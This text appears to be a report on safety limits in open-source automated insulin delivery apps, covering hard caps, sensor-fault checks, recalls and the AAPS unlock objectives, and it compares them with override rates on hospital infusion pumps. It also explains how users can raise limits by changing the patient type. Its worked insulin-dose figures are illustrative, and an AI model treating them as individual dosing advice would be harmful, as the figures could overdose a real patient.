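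| Teenager | 10 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Adult | 17 | 10 | 22 | 7 |
| Insulin-resistant adult | 25 | 12 | 30 | 12 |
| Pregnant | 60 | 25 | 70 | 25 |

The adult ceiling of 10 U/h never affects the example person in normal use. Their limit is 2.4 U/h now and 3.0 U/h in the hour when their scheduled basal rate is highest, and their pump won't deliver more than 6 U/h. The ceiling becomes the tightest of these limits only for adults whose highest basal rate is above about 3.3 U/h and whose pump allows more than 10 U/h. For children, this happens at a highest basal rate of about 0.7 U/h.

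For everyone else, the ceiling helps protect against typing errors. Tandem's example for its own basal limit is a missing decimal point, which turns 0.2 U/h into 2.0 U/h. A relative limit doesn't protect against such errors because it rises with the mistyped rate. If the example person enters 10 instead of 1.0 as their highest rate, a limit of three times that rate becomes 30 U/h.

Another AAPS setting would catch this mistake. Users choose their own maximum basal rate, and AAPS recommends four times the highest scheduled rate, which is 4 U/h here. This setting normally has no effect, because the limit of three times the highest scheduled rate is lower. It matters only when a basal rate or a multiplier is wrong. If a user types 40 instead of 4.0 for this setting, the hard limit still caps the rate at 10 U/h.

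The example person would therefore have to make two mistakes before the hard limit took effect, and they'd still be in danger when it did. Half an hour at 10 U/h delivers 4.7 units more than their schedule, enough to lower glucose by 235 mg/dL. At their pump's limit of 6 U/h, the extra would be 2.7 units, enough to lower it by 135 mg/dL. One ceiling for all adults has to be high enough for those who need the most insulin, so for anyone else it can only reduce the size of an enormous overdose.

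AAPS's documentation has given two sets of ceilings on max IOB. One edition of *OpenAPS features*, which doesn't list the pregnant patient type that AAPS introduced in January 2021, gives them as 3, 7, 12 and 25 units. A partly German edition, *OpenAPS Funktionen*, covers features from version 3.2, released in October 2023. Its text gives the same figures, plus 40 for pregnancy, but a table at the bottom of the page gives 7, 13, 22, 30 and 70. A later edition also has both sets, while the current documentation has only the higher one.

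AAPS most likely raised the ceilings and left the old text in place. Someone added 40 to the lower list after the pregnant type existed, which suggests that the lower ceilings still applied in early 2021. If so, the change came between then and the edition covering version 3.2. The release notes list changes as small as a new icon, but not this one.

The ceilings may have been raised because the old ones left no room for automatic insulin after a maximum bolus. Each new ceiling is 2 to 10 units above the maximum bolus for the same patient type, whereas the old ones were below it, or equal to it for insulin-resistant adults. After the 2018 change in what max IOB counts, a teenager who took the maximum bolus of 10 units under a ceiling of 7 would have received no automatic insulin until 3 units had worn off. The old ceilings also ruled out the recommended setting for some people. For an adult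 with an average meal bolus of 10 units and a highest rate of 1.5 U/h, the AAPS formula recommends starting at 14.5 units, but the old ceiling was 12. This explanation fits the figures, but no AAPS source confirms it.

The change makes no difference to the example person, whose 8 units are below both adult ceilings. For children, the ceiling rose from 3 to 7 units. A parent who relied on the old text would have believed that the app could not be set above 3 units, when it accepted up to 7.

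### Refusing a command, reducing it, or reducing it silently

When a command exceeds a limit, software can refuse it or reduce it to the highest permitted value, with or without telling the user.

The pump rejects any rate above its maximum, so a controller that relied on the pump to enforce the limit could leave a person with high glucose without any extra insulin. Suppose the controller calculates a rate of 8 U/h for the example person and the pump's maximum is 6 U/h. The pump would reject the command and continue at 0.6 U/h. OpenAPS avoids this by reading the maximum from the pump and lowering the rate before sending the command. Reducing an automatic dose generally works well, because a partial correction is better than none and the controller recalculates five minutes later.

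The user's own commands are different. iAPS applies its limits without any alert, and does so differently for each kind of command, according to its *Pump Settings*:

- If the controller wants a basal rate above the maximum, iAPS sets the maximum.
- If the user sets a temporary rate above the maximum by hand, nothing happens and the current rate continues.
- If the user enters a bolus of 6 units and the maximum is 5, iAPS delivers 5.
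- If the user enters 150 grams of carbohydrate and the maximum is 125, iAPS records 125.

Trio's *Pump Settings*, a near copy of the iAPS page, describes the same behaviour. According to both pages, the carbohydrate limit doesn't yet apply to entries that arrive through Nightscout or a watch, so 150 grams can count in full or in part depending on where the user enters them.

The missing unit of insulin leaves the example person's glucose 50 mg/dL higher than intended, but the controller can make up the difference later because it has the full meal on record and the pump's history shows 5 units. The missing 25 grams are harder to correct because the controller has no record of them and can respond only after glucose rises. In either case, a user who doesn't know about the reduction may blame the carb ratio. If they change it from 10 to 8, they will get a quarter more insulin than they need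 for every ordinary meal.

Silent reduction can also hide a typing error. Suppose the example person wants 2.5 units, types 25, and has a maximum bolus of 5. iAPS would deliver 5 units, 2.5 more than they wanted, and the excess would lower their glucose by 125 mg/dL. If the app refused the bolus and explained why, they would see the mistake and correct it.

Other software does notify the user. The app for InPen, an insulin pen that records its doses, shows an alert if a recommended dose exceeds the user's maximum, either alone or combined with other recent doses, according to Medtronic's *How to set up your therapy settings*. AAPS also notifies the user, but about a time limit. In its open-loop mode, where the user approves each change, it rejects any suggestion more than about nine minutes old and shows a message that begins "This suggestion is too old. Nothing was sent to the pump."

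One limit in the OpenAPS algorithm originally reduced doses silently but was later changed to an open refusal. The algorithm treats any carb ratio below 3 grams per unit as 3, because its developers considered lower values impossible. In *Allow deviation from original oref0*, a request to Trio's developers, LiroyvH (2024) pointed out that some people with high insulin resistance need lower ratios. At a ratio of 2, a 60-gram meal takes 30 units, but the algorithm would use 3 and calculate 20. LiroyvH recalled that iAPS noted this only in its log, so users saw dosing suggestions they couldn't explain. The iAPS developers later removed the limit from their copy of the algorithm.

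The original developers were no longer sure why they had added the minimum. Their best guess was that it guarded against errors in converting blood glucose between mg/dL and mmol/L, which differ by a factor of 18. AAPS sets a lower minimum of 2 grams per unit for most patient types and 0.3 for the pregnant type.

Trio kept the limit at 3, but another contributor replied that from version 1.0 the settings screen would not accept a lower ratio. Someone who needs a ratio of 2 still can't use it, but they find out when they enter the number rather than after several meals with too little insulin.

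## What dose limits miss, and the layers that back them up

All the limits described so far restrict how much insulin the controller may give, regardless of whether the sensor reading behind a dose is accurate. In May 2019 the FDA warned the public against unauthorised diabetes devices after a report of an overdose that followed false readings.

### The overdose reported in 2019

The patient wore an FDA-authorised glucose sensor. Such sensors send an electronic signal that another device has to convert into a glucose value. This patient used an add-on reader whose conversion formula the FDA had never evaluated, and the reader sent its values to an unauthorised AID system. That system gave too much insulin in response to "repeated incorrect high glucose values", according to the agency's account reproduced in Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication*. The patient needed medical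 treatment but survived, an FDA spokeswoman said in the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019).

*Patient Use of Unapproved Diabetes Management Devices Poses Insulin Dosing Risks* (Mulero, 2019) reports that the FDA did not establish whether the glucose values were wrong or the dosing software had malfunctioned and misread the signal. According to the agency's press release, the sensor system had been marketed illegally.

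The developers of OpenAPS, Loop and AndroidAPS responded in a joint statement on Twitter. According to AJMC's *FDA Issues Warning on Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas*, they said the incident happened outside the United States and the patient had recovered, and they asked users to report any adverse events. The OpenAPS developers, quoted by Mulero, said the warning was based on a single patient, who wore Abbott's FreeStyle Libre sensor with a reader called the MiaoMiao. The patient's self-built dosing system ran some form of the OpenAPS algorithm, but the developers did not know which system it was or which version it used. They had tried to find out more but received nothing.

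The two accounts are compatible, but neither gives the facts that matter most for judging dose limits: how much insulin the system delivered, over what time, and what limits were in force. The limits may have kept the overdose from being lethal, or the patient may have raised them beforehand.

### How a false reading stays within every limit

An overdose like this could happen to the example person with every limit intact. They are asleep, their true glucose is 120 mg/dL and their target is 100, but the reader sends 250 every five minutes. As in the earlier stuck-sensor example, the basic formula calls for 3 units of insulin on board.

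The full OpenAPS calculation goes further, because it also compares the change in glucose with the change that insulin should be causing. Suppose 4 units are on board. A unit lasts about two hours on average, so about 2 units should act in the next hour and lower glucose by 100 mg/dL. The readings do not fall at all. The controller attributes the missing fall to something that is pushing glucose up, such as food, and assumes that this will continue for up to another half hour. That adds 50 mg/dL to the prediction, which calls for one more unit. Insulin on board therefore settles at about 4 units:

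insulin on board = (false reading − target) ÷ (0.75 × ISF)

The 0.75 is there because a quarter of the insulin on board should act within the half hour, and the controller replaces the effect it cannot detect.

| Reading stuck at (mg/dL) | Units by the basic formula | Units with the missing fall added | Fall in true glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 2.7 | 133 |
| 250 | 3 | 4 | 200 |
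| 300 | 4 | 5.3 | 267 |
| 400 | 6 | 8 | 400 |

In every row, the calculated fall in glucose is larger than the starting level of 120 mg/dL. The body would release some stored glucose to counter it, but someone asleep with 4 or more surplus units of insulin could still die.

Even the last row is within the max IOB of 8 units that AAPS's formula gives this person. The cap on each super micro bolus (SMB) slows the build-up, and overnight it would hold insulin on board to about 6 units. In hours when the scheduled rate is 1.0 U/h, the cap rises from 0.3 to 0.5 units per dose, and the controller can reach the full 8 units. The result is an overdose, even though each dose is small and the total is within max IOB.

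Lowering max IOB would not solve this. To keep the person at 70 mg/dL or above after a false reading, the limit would have to be (120 − 70) ÷ 50 = 1 unit, but an average meal takes 5. If a reading of 400 were true, 6 units would be the right correction, so a limit that blocked this dose after a false reading would also block it when the person needed it. The older Advanced Meal Assist (AMA) was less exposed to this problem because its max IOB did not have to leave room for meals. At the default of 2 units, a false reading could still lower this person's glucose by 100 mg/dL.

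### Checking the readings

Missing readings are the easiest fault to handle. *Basal Adjustments*, a guide for Loop users, explains that if Loop lacks any of the data it needs, it lets the current temporary rate run out, which takes 30 minutes at most, and the pump goes back to its schedule. Commercial systems do much the same. Control-IQ, the automatic dosing in Tandem's pumps, switches off after 20 minutes without sensor data and back on when the data return, according to a comparison by ADCES (2026). Loop also stops if it finds a glucose value dated in the future, which can happen when someone changes the phone's clock. LoopKit, the project behind Loop's code and documentation, notes that the user might not realize why Loop stopped.

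A single false reading does limited harm. OpenAPS avoids relying heavily on any one measurement, because a sensor can send a wrong value when it is failing or when the wearer is lying on it. The small dose caps also limit the example person to at most one SMB of 0.3 units after a false high, enough to lower glucose by 15 mg/dL, and the controller gets a new reading five minutes later.

Repeated false readings are the dangerous kind, and AAPS has several defences against them. One is to restrict SMBs for people whose sensor might produce such readings. The options to give SMBs at any time of day, or for six hours after a meal, are available only with a source of readings that AAPS classes as reliable. The first FreeStyle Libre is excluded because, if it fails, it may keep repeating old data indefinitely. People with an excluded sensor can still receive SMBs while the app calculates that they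 have carbohydrate left to digest, or when the user sets a low temporary target.

A second defence checks for readings that barely change. With the Libre 1 and several other sources, AAPS treats the data as wrong if the glucose readings have changed by less than 2 mg/dL in 45 minutes. It then cancels any raised basal rate and gives no correction insulin until the readings change again.

The flat-reading check works much better because of the ban on SMBs. At the maximum temporary rate of 2.4 U/h, the example person gets 1.35 extra units in 45 minutes. That would lower their glucose from 120 to about 52 mg/dL, which needs treatment, though 14 grams of sugar would offset the drop. If they instead got an SMB of 0.3 units every five minutes with the basal rate at zero, they would get 2.25 extra units in the same time, enough to lower their glucose from 120 to 7 mg/dL.

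Random noise in sensor readings can look like a fast rise and trigger SMBs for a meal that nobody ate. Some sensors report how noisy their signal is, and AAPS can hold back SMBs when the data are too unreliable. AAPS's *Smoothing blood glucose data* bars round-the-clock SMBs for all three generations of Libre because they don't report noise, while the project's current list of features names only the first. The smoothing page also bars them for a Dexcom sensor, but only if the app that relays its readings leaves out the noise level. Since version 3.2, AAPS can also smooth the readings itself. The setting it recommends trying first changes the most recent reading, which most influences the next dose.

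AAPS treats duplicate readings most strictly. They usually come from two programs uploading the same sensor's data, and they make it impossible to calculate a reliable trend. AAPS responds by switching to its Low Glucose Suspend mode, which protects against lows but does not correct highs. It stays in this mode after the duplicates are gone, until the user selects the normal mode again.

This choice is cautious, and it has left people with high glucose. When AAPS 3.0 came out, a bug in xDrip, an app many people use to collect sensor readings, was producing duplicate readings. The AAPS release notes warned that the bug kept AAPS from running in closed loop at all and told Dexcom users to switch from xDrip to another app until the bug was fixed. Nothing was wrong with the sensors or the controller. A few days with less automation is a much smaller harm than an overdose.

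None of these checks detects a false reading that looks normal. Suppose a reader adds 100 mg/dL to every value. Its readings would still rise after meals and fall with insulin, so they would not be flat, noisy or repeated. By steering the reported glucose toward 100, the controller would push the true glucose toward zero. The low-glucose cut-off would not help because the reported value would never be low. In its account of the 2019 case, FDA does not say whether the repeated high values were identical, so it is unclear whether the flat-reading check would have caught them.

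To find an error like that, someone has to measure glucose another way, normally with a drop of blood from a fingertip. In at least one commercial system, according to the comparison by ADCES, a long period at maximum insulin delivery sets off an alarm that prompts the user to confirm the sensor's accuracy, although the system keeps dosing automatically in the meantime. Prolonged maximum delivery is a sensible trigger because falsely high readings cause it. A blocked pump tube also causes it, but in that case the readings are true and the insulin isn't reaching the body, so a fingertip test can distinguish the two.

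### Checking what people enter

A wrong food entry can lead to a wrong dose, just as a wrong sensor reading can. If the example person types 600 grams instead of 60, the dose comes to 60 units. AAPS therefore caps the carbohydrate that its bolus calculator may dose for. With a cap of 100 grams, the calculator would stop at 10 units, and the maximum bolus might reduce that further. The cap in iAPS applies to a single entry, and its documentation suggests a second entry for anyone who ate more, so the cap catches slips without limiting the total.

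Dose limits don't catch a false entry that is believable. Older versions of Loop read carbohydrate entries from Apple's Health app, which other apps can also write to. *Safety Tips*, a page of Loop's documentation, warns that users could receive insulin for food they had logged in a diet app such as MyFitnessPal. If someone logs a dinner with 60 grams of carbohydrate and then skips it, Loop still calculates a need for 6 units of insulin to cover it.

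The same page describes an error in the other direction. A parent entered their child's fingertip glucose reading in the Health app's insulin record. The reading was in mmol/L, where normal values are small enough to look like insulin doses, so Loop showed 10 units on board that the pump had never delivered. With an ISF of 50, those 10 units would lower the predicted glucose by 500 mg/dL. The controller would then withhold insulin from a child who needed it, which upper limits on dosing can't prevent.

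Hard dose limits catch typing errors only if the patient type is set correctly. AAPS advises against choosing a type older than the patient, because a missed decimal point could then cause an overdose. If a parent types 15 units instead of 1.5, the child limit of 5 units does not allow the dose, but the adult limit of 17 does.

In 2023 a software fault in a commercial app caused this decimal-point error. The Omnipod 5 is an AID system from Insulet with a small pump that sticks to the skin. Its Android app ignored a decimal point typed as the first character, according to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*. An entry of ".2" became 2 units and ".20" could become 20, which is 10 or 100 times the intended dose. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States. The FDA put it in its most serious class and recorded two injuries and no deaths.

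For the example person, a maximum bolus of 8 units would stop the 20-unit dose but not the 2-unit dose, which is an ordinary amount. The last check on the smaller error was a confirmation screen that showed the mistaken dose, so catching it depended on the user reading the screen. Many users probably did read it, since two reported injuries is a small number for an app in use for months, although the reports may be incomplete.

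Similar errors appeared after the decimal point fix. In May 2025 Insulet recalled the iPhone version because it did not recognise a comma as a decimal separator, so a user whose phone had foreign regional settings could enter 0.1 units and get 1. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) lists 122,823 downloads and about 80,000 active users. That September, Insulet warned that pressing on an entry field in the same app to magnify it while tapping a number could type the digit twice, turning 2 units into 22. The FDA also recorded this fault.

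Insulet released a corrected Android app on 7 December 2023 and made the old one unusable after 20 December until the user updated. Open-source developers cannot install anything on a user's phone. AAPS comes closest to forcing an update by giving versions an expiry date, after which they run only in Low Glucose Suspend mode.

### Where the limits are enforced

An AID system can enforce a limit in four places. The settings screen checks a number once, when someone types it. The controller applies its limits to every dose it calculates. The phone's login controls who can make a change, and Loop requires it before saving new limits for some pumps. The login stops a child who picks up the phone but not a parent who types the wrong number. The pump's firmware, the manufacturer's software inside the pump, runs on separate hardware, so a bug in the app cannot switch off its limits.

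How much the owner can use that last place depends on the pump.

| Pump | Maximum the owner can set in the pump | Where the owner sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Medtronic | basal rate and bolus | on the pump |
| Dana | basal rate and bolus | on the pump, in a menu for doctors |
| Medtrum Nano | insulin per hour and per day | in the app |
| Tandem | programmed basal rate | on the pump or in Tandem's app |
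| Omnipod | none | — |

A Medtronic 630G blocks any basal or temporary rate above the owner's maximum, according to MiniMed's *Setting a Max Basal Rate*. Dana pumps have an equivalent menu, according to LoopKit. The Omnipod has only its manufacturer's built-in limits, so when someone uses it with an open-source app, only the app has limits that account for their own needs. Tandem's pumps let the owner set a limit, but Tandem notes that that limit does not affect Control-IQ.

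The Medtrum Nano is the only pump here that can limit total insulin over a day, which max IOB cannot do. Its default limits are loose, at 25 units an hour and 80 a day, according to AAPS's *Medtrum Nano / 300U*. For the example person, 25 units could lower glucose by 1,250 mg/dL. They could choose tighter limits, but the hourly one has to allow a 5-unit meal bolus, so a controller giving 0.3 units every five minutes, or 3.6 units an hour, would not reach it on its own.

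The daily limit has a different weakness. LoopKit explains that the pump counts from midnight, so a full day's allowance becomes available around the time the user goes to sleep. A faulty controller delivering 3.6 units an hour would give 29 units by eight in the morning. That would not reach a daily limit of 50, which would be reasonable for someone who normally uses 30 to 40. If the pump does reach a limit, it sounds an alarm and stops all insulin until someone resets it, whereas a controller that falls back to the scheduled rate would keep delivering some.

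A limit in the pump may also depend on the app. The Medtrum limits take effect in the pump, but their values come from the phone. At least some versions of Loop have overwritten the maximum basal rate on Medtronic pumps to match Loop's own setting, so one mistyped number would change both. OpenAPS reads the pump's maximum without changing it. An older edition of AAPS's documentation advised users to enter the same maximum in the pump and the app. This protects against a typing error, which would have to happen twice to defeat both limits, but not against a badly chosen number.

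The next table sets out which protections share a cause of failure.

| What fails | Protections that fail with it | Protections that still work |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor or its reader | dose calculation, low-glucose cut-off, low alarms, remote monitoring | caps on dose, rate and insulin on board; the pump's maximum; a fingertip test |
| The controller's code | possibly any limit in the same code | the pump's maximum; alarms in the sensor's own app |
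| A setting that someone mistyped | relative limits that the app calculates from it | hard limits; a pump maximum set separately |
| The phone | controller, settings screen, login, alerts | the pump, which returns to its schedule |

Phones are a growing concern for commercial systems too, because many now use them for alarms. The FDA (2025) warned that it had received reports of people missing phone alerts from glucose sensors, pumps and AID systems, and asked users to check their settings, especially after an update or a change of phone. An iPhone's Focus mode, which silences notifications during sleep, can suppress ordinary glucose alerts unless the user has allowed them. The pump and controller still work in such a case, but someone who expects an alarm to wake them may sleep through a low.

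False readings disable more protections than any other fault, because the protections that respond to low glucose all use the same sensor. A family member watching from another city sees the same false 250 that the controller uses. AAPS's documentation warns that the app's safety features are built on those of the hardware, and tells users to choose a fully functioning pump with FDA or European approval. The reader in the 2019 case had no FDA authorisation. But the AAPS documentation also explains how to display the battery level of a MiaoMiao 2, a reader of the same make, so the project evidently expects some users to connect their sensors through one.

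## Deciding who may raise a limit and when

AAPS only advises users on what hardware to buy, but it controls how soon they get automatic dosing. The app starts with most of its dosing functions locked, and users unlock them by completing ten numbered objectives. Version 4.0.0, released on 31 October 2026, still worked this way.

### Ten objectives

AAPS's *Completing the Objectives* gives these requirements:

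| Objective | New function | What the user has to do | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glucose display | Connect a sensor and a pump, which can be a virtual one | none |
| 2 | — | Carry out six tasks in the app, such as disconnecting the pump for an hour as if for a shower | none |
| 3 | — | Pass a multiple-choice exam | none |
| 4 | Dosing suggestions | Accept at least 20 suggested basal rates | 7 days |
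| 5 | — | Study how the controller reaches its suggestions, set a maximum basal rate, switch to a real pump | none |
| 6 | Automatic withholding of insulin | Run with max IOB forced to zero and check the settings | 5 days |
| 7 | Automatic extra insulin | Raise max IOB slowly, then lower the glucose target | 1 day |
| 8 | Autosens, which adjusts settings from recent data | Review the basal rates and ratios | 7 days |
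| 9 | Super micro boluses (SMBs) | Read about SMBs and use them | 28 days |
| 10 | Automation rules that the user writes | Write a simple rule | 28 days |

The waits add up to 76 days. The AAPS project expects the first eight objectives to take about six weeks and the last two to take up to three months or longer.

The order follows how quickly each function could cause an overdose. In objective 4, the user must approve every command before it reaches the pump. In objective 6, the controller runs in Low Glucose Suspend mode, so it can't give extra insulin. In objective 7, it can give extra insulin through temporary basal rates, up to 1.8 U/h above schedule for the example person while asleep. From objective 9, SMBs can raise the excess to 3.0 U/h.

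Each function unlocks when its objective starts, so the 28 days in objective 9 are practice with SMBs and delay access only to the automation rules. A user can receive their first SMB after 20 days of compulsory waiting, and the controller may have been able to add insulin for only the last eight of those days.

The exam tests whether the user has read the documentation. A question can have several correct answers, and a wrong attempt locks the question for an hour. The app may change the order of the answers before the next attempt. A question with four options has 15 combinations, so reading the relevant page is quicker than guessing, which could take most of a day. Some users still find this the hardest objective. Anyone can ask for hints in the project's Facebook and Discord groups, so a pass doesn't prove that someone worked out the answers alone.

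In Objective 6, the user tests their settings on their own body while the controller can do little harm. Suppose the example person's scheduled basal rate is 0.2 U/h too high. With an insulin sensitivity factor (ISF) of 50, their glucose would fall by about 10 mg/dL an hour, and the controller would keep shutting off insulin to stop the fall. The user can tell from frequent shut-offs over five days that the rate is wrong. They also have to correct high glucose by hand during this stage, which lets them check the ISF.

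AAPS tells users to refine their settings if they have frequent or severe lows, but it doesn't require any particular glucose result, so someone who goes low every night can move on after five days. The app also doesn't enforce a slow increase in max IOB during objective 7. The example person could enter the recommended starting point of 8 units on the first day. In simple mode, the app chooses the value for them.

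Even a careful user has tested the system only in ordinary conditions. The last two objectives give them at least 56 days with SMBs. Suppose a dangerous sensor fault, such as a run of false high readings, happens to each user once in three years on average, or once in 1,095 days. The chance of getting through 56 days without one is

(1 − 1/1,095)⁵⁶ ≈ 95%

About 19 in 20 users would finish the objectives without finding out how their system responds to that fault. After a year, 72% still would not have encountered it. Longer waits are a poor way to find rare faults, and a user who encounters one may be hurt. A developer can learn more by feeding false readings to a controller whose pump isn't attached to anyone. Completing the objectives is good evidence that a person can run the system on a normal day, but it doesn't justify removing the caps on dose and rate.

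The evidence also goes out of date. A child grows, or an adult's insulin needs change, and the settings from objective 6 may no longer be right. AAPS leaves it to users to decide whether to reset an objective. When a new version adds an exam question, the app marks it as incomplete, but users keep the functions they already had. They are forced to start again only if they lose their phone without a backup of the settings file, which has nothing to do with whether they can use the system safely.

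### Patient types and engineering mode

The hard limits in AAPS depend on the patient type the user picks from a menu, not on the objectives. The AAPS advice to users who start hitting the limits is that "it's time to move one step up". For a child with unusually high insulin needs, moving up conflicts with the advice not to choose a type older than the patient, and the parent has to decide.

Users can change the patient type in the settings. If the app blocks a 6-unit bolus for a child, a parent can select "teenager", raise the maximum bolus and give the dose without changing the code. The pregnancy limits are the only ones users can't raise from the menu, and they allow a bolus 12 times as large as the child limit does.

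The menu does protect against slips. Users have to go to another screen to change the type, so they can't do it by leaving out a decimal point. The menu's main drawback is that it raises every limit together. The parent who wanted one more unit at dinner also gets a basal rate limit two and a half times as high, which they didn't need. Separate choices for each limit would avoid this but give users more settings to get wrong.

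AAPS restricts its experimental algorithms more tightly. Auto ISF, which strengthens or weakens the ISF according to how glucose behaves, runs only in a build made from the development branch, the copy of the code where developers work on unfinished features. AAPS's *Development branch* explains that the user must also turn on engineering mode by creating a file with that name in a particular folder. The algorithm doesn't appear in the menu of a normal release, and AAPS notes that completing the objectives does not unlock it.

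This gate selects people who can build software from a different branch and find a folder on a phone. They are more likely to be able to read a log file when something breaks, which the project needs from testers, but they don't necessarily know more about insulin than other users. The documentation is inconsistent about what testers should do. The page on the development branch tells them to use it on a separate phone and not for actual dosing. The instructions for Auto ISF tell experienced users to change one value at a time and watch the result for several days, which makes little sense unless the algorithm is dosing someone.

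### Loop's guardrails

Loop puts guardrails on the settings themselves. Each has a permitted range and, inside it, a narrower recommended range. Loop's *Therapy Settings* lists them:

| Setting | Permitted | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Correction range (the glucose target) | 87 to 180 mg/dL | 100 to 115 mg/dL |
| Glucose safety limit | 67 to 110 mg/dL | 74 to 80 mg/dL |
| Insulin sensitivity factor (ISF) | 10 to 500 mg/dL per unit | 16 to 399 mg/dL per unit |
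| Carb ratio | 2 to 150 grams per unit | 4 to 28 grams per unit |

Loop gives basal insulin and recommends boluses only if it predicts that glucose will stay above the glucose safety limit for the next three hours. The target can't be lower than this limit, so raising the limit to 95 also rules out a target of 90.

Users choose each value on a dial. Recommended values appear in black, values outside that range in yellow, and the lowest and highest permitted values in red. A user who picks a value outside the recommended range must acknowledge a warning. Users can't go beyond the red values unless they have edited the code.

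Loop's colours mark unusual values, whether cautious or risky. A target of 150 mg/dL leaves a wide margin above low blood sugar and a target of 90 leaves little, but both appear in yellow. Loop's guidance for new users is therefore that it is always fine to pick a yellow or even a red value when being cautious. This is sensible advice, but it means that the first time many people see the warning, they acknowledge it and carry on. If they later choose a risky value, they see the same colour, and only the wording of the message differs.

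A black value can be dangerous too. If the example person enters an ISF of 16 instead of 50, the value appears in black. To bring their glucose from 200 to 100 mg/dL, Loop would then calculate 6.25 units instead of 2, enough to lower their glucose by more than 300 mg/dL. Loop's range, like the hard limits in AAPS, is wide enough for everyone, so it can't flag a value that is wrong for one person. The guardrail for the maximum basal rate does adjust to the user, but its recommended range extends to 6.4 times their highest scheduled rate, well above the multiples that users typically choose.

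Changing any of these settings requires the same face, fingerprint or passcode check as a manual bolus. A child who carries the phone and knows the passcode can therefore change their own limits.

Loop has a hard stop for large boluses. If the user enters more than their maximum bolus, the app shows a message and does not deliver that amount. Many users set the maximum at 9 or 9.9 units so that the app blocks the dose if they type 10 instead of 1.0. They set this limit themselves, in advance, because they expect to make that mistake one day.

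### Warnings and hard stops on hospital pumps

Hospitals have far more data on how people respond to warnings and hard stops. A hospital infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse programs. "Smart" pumps also have a drug library, in which the hospital sets dose limits for each drug. If a dose exceeds a soft limit, the pump shows an alert that the nurse can override. If it exceeds a hard limit, the nurse can't run that dose from the library.

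Nurses override most soft-limit alerts. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020 and found an average override rate of 92.9% for soft limits. Its authors all work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, but the figure is in line with other research. *High-alert medication administration and intravenous smart pumps* (Marwitz, Giuliano and Su, 2019) found that clinicians at several hospitals overrode most alerts, whatever type of pump they used. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) reported an override rate of 79% for doses above the soft maximum in a neonatal intensive care unit.

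Repetition is probably part of the reason. The pumps that Souza and colleagues studied produced one alert for every three infusions programmed from the library. In the neonatal unit, a single patient accounted for three quarters of all alerts in one month. After dismissing the same message dozens of times for a patient who needs a high dose, a nurse has little reason to read it closely.

Many overrides are also correct, because a very sick patient may need an unusual dose. Neither of these two studies could determine how many. The closest evidence concerns alerts that doctors see when they order drugs on a computer. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Three of them, all from intensive care, give separate figures for dose alerts, and their assessors judged 44%, 85% and 89% of the overrides appropriate.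 These figures vary too much to give a typical rate, and ordering a drug is a different task from programming a pump. Even in the study with the highest figure, assessors judged about one override in nine inappropriate.

Hard limits stop fewer doses. Over three years, the neonatal unit's pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some at 7 to 29 times the permitted dose. Melton and colleagues checked 20 of these attempts and found that 15 were real discrepancies. The other five may have been nurses running the pump fast to fill its tubing. If the sample is typical, the limits stopped about 120 real errors in 370,000 infusion starts.

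*Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) studied five hospitals that added hard limits for drugs that raise blood pressure. It compared 19,377 pump entries made before the change with 46,303 made after it, all in 2013 and 2014. The share of alerts that were effective rose from 23% to 37%, though some of that rise is probably automatic, since nobody can override a hard limit. The average size of the excess is more informative. It fell from 188% above the soft limit (nearly three times the limit) to 95% above it (about twice the limit). The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes may have contributed.

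None of this shows how many patients the limits saved from harm. Souza and colleagues credit hard limits with 68% of "good catches" (alerts after which staff changed the infusion), but they count every hard-limit alert as a good catch by definition. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which smart pumps averted 36,942 deviations from the limits in 124,229 infusion programs. Most of those deviations may have been harmless, since it is unlikely that nearly a third of infusions would have hurt someone.

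Direct observation gives less favourable results. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018) compared 2,008 infusions, observed in 16 English hospital trusts between 2015 and 2016, with the doctors' orders. It found errors in 10.3% of infusions on smart pumps and 10.8% on other pumps, a difference that could easily be chance. The library had no suitable entry for a third of the smart-pump infusions. Many of the errors were also ones that no dose limit could catch, such as giving a fluid that nobody had ordered.

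This result is compatible with the neonatal one, in which hard stops occurred about once in 2,300 infusion starts. The English study included only 640 infusions on smart pumps, so at that rate its observers would probably not have seen a hard stop. They also would not have counted an error that a pump had already blocked. Hard limits can prevent rare, very large overdoses without changing the everyday error rate.

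A nurse can also get round a hard limit by programming the pump outside the drug library, where its limits don't apply. *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, describes how a busy health worker can enter the wrong flow rate outside the library and seriously injure a patient. In the data from Souza and colleagues, staff ran about 4% of infusions outside the library, and 13% in the neonatal unit. A hard limit that is too tight may therefore lead staff to use a mode with less protection than a soft limit would have given.

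Hospitals can at least see this happening. The Joint Commission advises them to monitor overrides and bypasses, and to treat frequent alerts as a sign that the limits may need changing. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a 2023 review, describes a hospital where departments outside intensive care bypassed the library 34% of the time. Staff investigated, found that some limits were too restrictive, and changed them. Open-source developers have no comparable record and depend largely on people telling them when a limit is too tight, as LiroyvH did about Trio's minimum carb ratio.

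## How users changed or got round the limits

A user who finds a limit too tight can raise a setting, give the controller false data, edit the code or move to an app with looser limits. The evidence comes from documentation, release notes, newsletters and a few interviews. It shows what people changed and often why, but rarely how many people made each change.

### Changes that need no code

Max IOB in iAPS starts at zero, so anyone who wants the controller to add insulin has to raise at least one limit. The iAPS settings guide encourages users to raise Max IOB slowly, but describes the multiples of 3 and 4 that cap the basal rate as unlikely to need adjustment. Max IOB doesn't apply to manual boluses, so users can exceed it at any time without changing a setting.

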